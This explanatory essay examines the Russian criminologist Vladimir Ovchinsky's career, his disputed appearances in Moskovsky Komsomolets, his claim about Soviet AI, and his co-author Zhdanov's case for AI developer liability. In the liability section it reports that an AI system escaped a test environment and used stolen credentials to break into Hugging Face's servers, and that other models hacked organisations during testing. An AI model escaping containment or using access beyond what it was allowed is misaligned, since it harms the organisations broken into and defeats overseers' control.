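# Vladimir Ovchinsky's writing in Moskovsky Komsomolets on technology, crime and security

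## Who is Vladimir Ovchinsky, and what has he published in Moskovsky Komsomolets?

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky, born in Moscow on 23 February 1955, is a Russian criminologist and retired police major general who ran Interpol's Russian bureau at the end of the 1990s. He comments on crime and policing in the Russian press, and he has written about the criminal use of artificial intelligence with Elena Larina, a frequent co-author. He also belongs to the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank. His work for Moskovsky Komsomolets (MK), a Moscow daily for general readers, is much harder to reconstruct than his career.

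Ovchinsky, a professor's son, graduated with honours in 1976 from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk. He spent the next ten years in the police of Moscow Oblast, the region around the capital, and then worked at the ministry's research institute from 1986 to 1992. He was an assistant to the minister from 1995 to 1997.

From 1997 to 1999 he headed Russia's Interpol bureau. Police in each member country use such an office to exchange requests and information with forces abroad. The Russian office was still new, since the Soviet Union had joined Interpol only in 1990 and the presidential decree on Russia's participation dates from 30 July 1996 (Фалалеев 2026, *Полицейская дипломатия*). The job matters for his later writing because it dealt with cross-border crime.

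He then worked from 1999 to 2001 as a journalist at Moskovskiye Novosti ("Moscow News"), a different newspaper from MK. He was briefly vice-president of the aluminium company SUAL before advising the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court from 2004 to 2011. He has also advised the interior minister and the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of post-Soviet states.

The dates of these posts come from general biographical summaries, which are weaker evidence than personnel records would be. His rank has separate support. *Владимир Овчинский*, his author page on the Russian news and comment site Особая буква, credits him in March 2012 as a criminologist and retired Interior Ministry major general. It also lists him as vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists, a professional association.

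MK began in Soviet times as a newspaper of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, and kept the name after the league was gone. It now publishes a printed paper and a website, mk.ru, with sections on politics, economics, crime and accidents, science, culture, sport and property, among others. It also posts its material on Telegram, VKontakte and other Russian platforms. Because MK is a general newspaper, a criminologist who appears in it is addressing readers who may have come for other subjects.

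The Izborsky Club is a much narrower institution. The writer Alexander Prokhanov founded it in September 2012, during celebrations of the 1,150th anniversary of Izborsk, an old town in the Pskov region, with support from the regional governor, Andrey Turchak. The club studies Russian foreign and domestic policy, and its members include several well-known nationalist and traditionalist intellectuals. Ovchinsky is also a member and has a page on the club's website, but his membership doesn't establish his views on any particular question. He also belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy.

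### The record in MK

A newspaper can carry an expert's views in a signed article, an interview or a comment within a news story, and these are not equal evidence of authorship. A signed article appears under Ovchinsky's name, alone or with a co-author, and he is responsible for its argument and wording. In an interview, most of the words are his, but a journalist chooses the questions and edits the replies. An expert comment is a few sentences from him in a journalist's news story, and the journalist chooses the subject and decides what to keep.

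Much of MK's recent AI coverage belongs to the last kind, in which MK's own story relies on an expert's knowledge. In *Эксперт объяснил возможности ИИ против преступников* (28 August 2026), the expert Luka Safonov explains which forensic tasks AI can perform and why courts do not always accept its conclusions. *Названы ключевые угрозы искусственного интеллекта* (15 July 2026), a survey of AI threats, draws on several people. It gives several paragraphs to the Russian futurist Yevgeny Kuznetsov's views on how countries with access to AI could pull away from the rest, and also reports the views of Arvind Gupta of the Digital India project. This does not make Kuznetsov an MK columnist, and the same standard should apply to Ovchinsky.

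Nine searches, four of the general web and five of news, found no signed article by Ovchinsky in MK, no interview with him and no expert comment from him. The searches were by his name, by theme and by the name of Yury Zhdanov, another co-author.

This is weak evidence that none exists. Every mk.ru page the searches returned dates from between June and October 2026, so nearly all of his career as a commentator remains unexamined. The searches also did not cover Larina's name, MK's own archive or its author pages, so they could easily have missed older texts, particularly joint articles with Larina.

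For now, there are no first or last dates for any articles by Ovchinsky in MK, and no way to tell how often they appeared, so there is no basis for calling them a column. A column is a series under a writer's name that appears at more or less regular intervals, so it would take a run of dated articles to show that he was a columnist. A single signed article would show only that he had written for MK.

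Even an author page might not show which articles Ovchinsky wrote. His page at Особая буква opened in May 2011 and lists twelve "publications", the latest from 22 March 2012, but at least two of them credit him as a commentator. The March item is a news story about the death of the Toulouse gunman Mohammed Merah. The other, from January 2012, is about attacks against police officers and credits both him and Dmitry Agranovsky as commentators. If MK has a similar page for him, a researcher would need to open each entry before counting it as an article.

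Zhdanov's own press appearances could also cause confusion, since he covers much of the same ground as Ovchinsky. He is a law professor and the executive secretary of a council that brings together the prosecutors general of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. His July 2026 interview with Falaleev about Interpol appeared in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, not in MK. In Life.ru's *Кто виноват и что делать?* (September 2026), Zhdanov argues that AI developers should be directly liable for crimes committed with their technology. That article belongs in neither Ovchinsky's bibliography nor MK's.

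## What does he say about AI, digital crime and Western security policy?

Without an MK text by Ovchinsky to work from, we cannot yet say what he has told the paper's readers about these subjects or how accurately he uses Western reports. He made a public claim about AI in September 2026, but to Tsargrad, a conservative Russian media outlet. His co-author Zhdanov discussed all three subjects in MK between July and November 2026. Zhdanov's views may not be Ovchinsky's, but they show what sort of argument the paper was printing.

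### The claim about Soviet AI

On 6 September 2026 Life.ru reported that Ovchinsky had told Tsargrad that Soviet work on AI was ahead of anything abroad, at a level neither the Americans nor the Chinese had dreamed of. His example is a "system for the mathematical management of society" by the scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov, which he says could have run both the military and the economy of a huge country. By his account, the national leadership had to approve its introduction, but fear of a bad reaction from the West stopped the project in 1988. He recalls that people were already talking about "artificial intelligence" at the time.

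Such a project could plausibly have existed. Ovchinsky was at the Interior Ministry's research institute in 1988 and could well have heard specialists discuss it. Soviet scientists had also wanted to manage the economy by computer for decades. The best-known plan was OGAS, a national computer network for economic planning that the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov promoted from the early 1960s. The country also had strengths in artificial intelligence. The Soviet program Kaissa won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, and Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed an influential statistical theory of learning in Moscow.

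The claim that the Soviet system was superior to American ones is much harder to support. Life.ru's story doesn't describe a task on which it beat an American system, or even give any record of it working. By Ovchinsky's own account, the project stopped before the system came into use, so its ability to run a national economy was never tested.

The state of Soviet hardware also weakens his argument. Around the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to model its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, and the country was still well behind the United States in computing in the late 1980s. A planning system for the whole economy would have needed a lot of computing power, and accurate data from enterprises that often had reasons to misreport their output. The comparison with China is more plausible, but China was also far behind the United States in 1988, so the comparison doesn't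 support the larger claim much.

It is also unclear how much of this was AI in the present sense. "Mathematical management" could mean a set of planning models that did not learn from data. Specialists' use of the term "artificial intelligence" is not evidence of how well their work performed.

Life.ru's story doesn't identify who blocked the project or what reaction they feared. It links to a Tsargrad story whose web address contains a stronger claim, roughly that a CIA agent gave Gorbachev an order and Russia fell back. That wording may be an editor's and not Ovchinsky's. The claim would need its own evidence, because it attributes the project's end to a Western act rather than to Soviet fear of Western opinion.

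The milder version has some merit. Gorbachev's government did care about its standing in the West in 1988, and a computer system for managing "society" might have looked sinister abroad. But without a document from 1988 that mentions the West, a domestic explanation seems more likely. A law in force from January 1988 gave state enterprises more freedom from the central planners, so a system for running the economy from the centre went against the government's own policy. The Politburo had also declined to back the full version of OGAS in 1970, long before Gorbachev, and historians largely blame rivalry between ministries.

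In this statement, Ovchinsky treats AI as a tool for governing a country. Life.ru's account has nothing about criminals or police using AI, or about people losing control of it.

### What Zhdanov told MK

Zhdanov's text on digital crime, *Кибервраг у ворот* ("Cyber-enemy at the gates"), appeared in MK on 24 July 2026. The occasion was a St Petersburg conference on crimes committed with information technology, in which he took part. MK introduces cybercrime as a worldwide evil unaffected by borders or politics, and the proposed remedy is for countries to fight it together. It lists the conference participants as UN staff and experts from Asia, Africa and the Commonwealth of Independent States. Such cooperation will be of limited use if Western governments stay out, since investigators often need records that American companies hold.

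He is more specific about AI. The Life.ru article in which he calls for developers to be held liable summarised a text that MK published the same day, 4 September 2026. He starts from Section 230, the American provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Zhdanov argues that this shield no longer makes sense for AI agents, because they don't just pass on users' content but also hold conversations, express their own views and carry out complex tasks without help. He also considers product liability law inadequate for autonomous systems.

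As evidence, he cites lawsuits against OpenAI and Google by families who blame chatbots for suicides, and a criminal investigation that Florida's attorney general opened after ChatGPT advised a gunman on where and when to attack. He wants to make developers finally responsible and forbid them to leave in a model "even the slightest possibility" of committing or assisting any crime.

American commentators share much of this diagnosis. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for AI model developers. Tucker (2026) describes in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* the legal uncertainty after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment. The system used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information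 it needed for a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Lawsuits are possible, but some legal experts in Tucker's article think a criminal case would be extremely hard to make. The models acted autonomously, and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack.

The gap is real, but Zhdanov seems partly wrong about where it lies. Section 230 expressly does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law, and the main obstacle to a federal prosecution is more likely to be proving intent. His claim about "Western" law is also mostly about American law. The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI.

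The remedy is too absolute to work as written. A ban on the slightest possibility of assistance would rule out most useful models, because much of the information a model needs to help an engineer defend a network would also help someone attack it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker a more practical standard based on what the company knew about the model's possible behaviour and what guardrails it had in place. Nelson hesitantly compared such a company to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked.

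In a June 2026 interview with Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Юрий Жданов призвал внедрять ИИ для защиты от дронов*, Zhdanov called for using AI to defend civilians against drones, including electronic maps of predicted strikes. He also warned about AI and the "nuclear button".

In *Названы главные могильщики Европы* ("Europe's chief gravediggers named"), published in MK on 12 November, Yashlavsky (2026) presents Zhdanov's explanation of why some Western political scientists are so hostile to Europe's leaders. The introduction attributes the word "gravediggers" to these critics, without naming them, and applies it to Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz, Ursula von der Leyen and Volodymyr Zelensky. It adds that these four are the loudest in demanding a place for Europe in talks on the continent's security. Attacks by Western commentators are decent evidence that these leaders are controversial at home, but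 they are poor evidence of what the leaders intend and don't settle whether Europe should take part in the talks.

### The Russian debate on liability

Russian agencies have focused on people who use AI to commit crimes. The Investigative Committee, the federal body that handles serious cases, has drafted a bill that would make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in the Criminal Code. On 24 September 2026 the Interior Ministry made a similar proposal, which Nakanune.ru reported in *МВД хочет строже наказывать за преступления с использованием ИИ*. Sergei Kalinin, a senior official in the ministry's department for digital crime, said the harsher penalty should apply to libel, illegal access to computer data and the creation of malware.

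Sergei Pashin, a retired federal judge, defended the approach in a July interview with the radio station Govorit Moskva. He argued that AI and other computer technology make crimes more dangerous, including ordinary ones such as fraud. But he noted that the code's list of aggravating circumstances is exhaustive, so adding a new one requires amending the law.

AI is becoming ordinary office software. If most fraudsters use it to write their letters, a penalty for using AI will no longer distinguish serious frauds from lesser ones. A rule based on the number of victims or the size of the loss might do that better.

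The approach also requires a human offender. Under Article 19 of the Russian Criminal Code, only a sane natural person above a certain age can bear criminal liability, which excludes AI systems and companies. Longer sentences for users would therefore do little about a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the system found its own way in during a test. Zhdanov's proposal does cover such cases, but in Russia it would have to mean charges against individual employees, or civil and administrative penalties for the company.

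Rashitkhanov (2026) argues in *Трансформация преступности под влиянием искусственного интеллекта* that criminologists have written about AI as a means of preventing crime but have paid too little attention to how it changes crime itself. Ovchinsky's work with Larina on the criminal use of AI could help fill this gap.

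## How do the newspaper texts draw on his books, and whom do they reach?

Ovchinsky was writing about crime and new technology well before the current interest in AI. He was the sole author of *Kriminologija i biotechnologii* (2005), a 191-page book on criminology and biotechnology from the Moscow publisher Norma. German libraries use this spelling of the title and list him as Ovčinskij. Norma also published *Матрица преступности* ("The Matrix of Crime"), which uses information theory to describe modern crime. Ovchinsky edited that book, but its authors are usually given as A. S. Ovchinsky and S. O. Chebotareva, so someone searching by surname alone could easily mistake him for its author.

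The best documented of his AI books is *Digital Revolution* (Larina and Ovchinsky, 2022), which covers the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence and the "internet of everything", a network that connects people and data as well as devices. Larina and Ovchinsky probably wrote most of it before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so a later newspaper article about chatbots or AI agents would have needed a good deal of new material.

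Russian criminologists also cite several of his earlier books on these subjects. He and Larina wrote *Криминал будущего уже здесь* ("The Crime of the Future Is Already Here", 2017), on criminals' use of new technology, *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime", 2018), on how criminals and police use AI, and *Искусственный интеллект. Этика и право* ("Artificial Intelligence. Ethics and Law", 2019). He alone wrote *Криминология цифрового мира* ("Criminology of the Digital World", 2018), a textbook for master's students. These years come from citations rather than publishers' records, so a bibliographer should check them.

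There is no MK text to compare with any of these books, so it isn't possible to show what he or an editor cut for newspaper readers, or whether any claims were made stronger. Even with a matching article and chapter, the dates would be needed to tell which came first, because commentators often build books out of their articles and the chapter could be an expansion of the newspaper version.

Ovchinsky's books can be as alarming as a tabloid article. In 2016 he and Larina published one called *Роботы-убийцы против человечества. Киберапокалипсис сегодня* ("Killer Robots Against Humanity: Cyber-Apocalypse Today"). The usual contrast between a cautious book and an alarming newspaper article is more likely to hold for the textbook, since students need definitions and references that a newspaper has no room for.

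Ovchinsky's general forecast that criminals would take up AI has held up well, but it was not a rare prediction in 2017. Marc Goodman, a former Los Angeles police officer who had also worked with Interpol, had made a similar case in *Future Crimes* two years earlier. Evidence of unusual foresight would be a specific prediction, such as a type of fraud and a rough date, that other writers at the time had missed or rejected.

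### How many people read a text in MK?

In August 2026 MK (2026) was offering early subscriptions to the printed paper for 2027, with home delivery. Reference works sometimes give the paper a circulation of nearly one million, but usually without a date, and that number would be a poor guide to 2026 after the long decline of printed newspapers. No dated figures have been found for MK's current print run or monthly web audience, or for the audience of the Izborsky Club's website and journal, so the two audiences can't yet be compared numerically.

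The readership of individual articles is a little easier to estimate. MK's web pages show an unlabelled number next to the time and section, which is probably a count of views. On the day of publication, this number was 448 for a report that Georgian border police had caught a man wanted through Interpol. It was 1,078 for *Полицейский-«особист» вымогал у коллеги 5 миллионов рублей за молчание* (2026), an exclusive about a police officer extorting money from a colleague, and 1,811 for an item on the sale of a controlling stake in the rival publisher Komsomolskaya Pravda.

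The first two stories are close to Ovchinsky's subjects, and their readership numbers are tiny compared with any plausible audience for the whole paper. The numbers were also recorded early, perhaps only minutes or hours after posting, and probably leave out people who read the stories in print or on Telegram. They are too limited to estimate how many people would read an article by him.

As a former adviser to senior officials, Ovchinsky could put an idea to them without publishing it in a newspaper. If one of his proposals appeared in a bill, his access to officials would be at least as likely an explanation as an article in MK.

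### Did MK carry him beyond the Izborsky Club?

Ovchinsky was in the general press before he was part of a small conservative circle, so MK probably wasn't his route from one to the other. He worked at Moskovskiye Novosti, one of the leading liberal papers of the perestroika years, more than a decade before the club existed. He also wrote for the magazine Ogonyok, apparently around 2007, and in April 2011 the Kazan news outlet Business Online ran a piece under a quotation from him about the "dictatorship of law".

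His page at Особая буква is the clearest example of his work appearing far outside Prokhanov's circle. The site's regular authors included Nikita Belykh, a former leader of the liberal party Union of Right Forces, the economist Yevgeny Yasin, and Grigory Pasko, a journalist who went to prison after reporting on the navy's nuclear waste. Besides the stories on Merah and on attacks against police officers, he commented there on an Interior Ministry forecast of rising crime, in December 2011, and on official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, in January 2012. The page shows no comments, but this is weak evidence of how many people read the stories.

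However, none of the page's five latest items is about AI or digital crime. They show that editors outside the club wanted him as an expert on police and terrorism. A narrower version of the idea could still be true, which is that MK brought his writing on technology to readers who would never have opened the books. The books do have a link to the club, since Knizhny Mir published some of his work with Larina in a series called the Izborsky Club Collection.

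His views on technology have reached a wider public outside MK at least once, when Life.ru picked up his claim about Soviet AI from Tsargrad. The theme was an old one for him. He had described himself in Zavtra, the newspaper Prokhanov founded, as a student of Pobisk Kuznetsov, the scientist whose system he was praising. That connection would have been relevant to Life.ru's readers in judging his claim.
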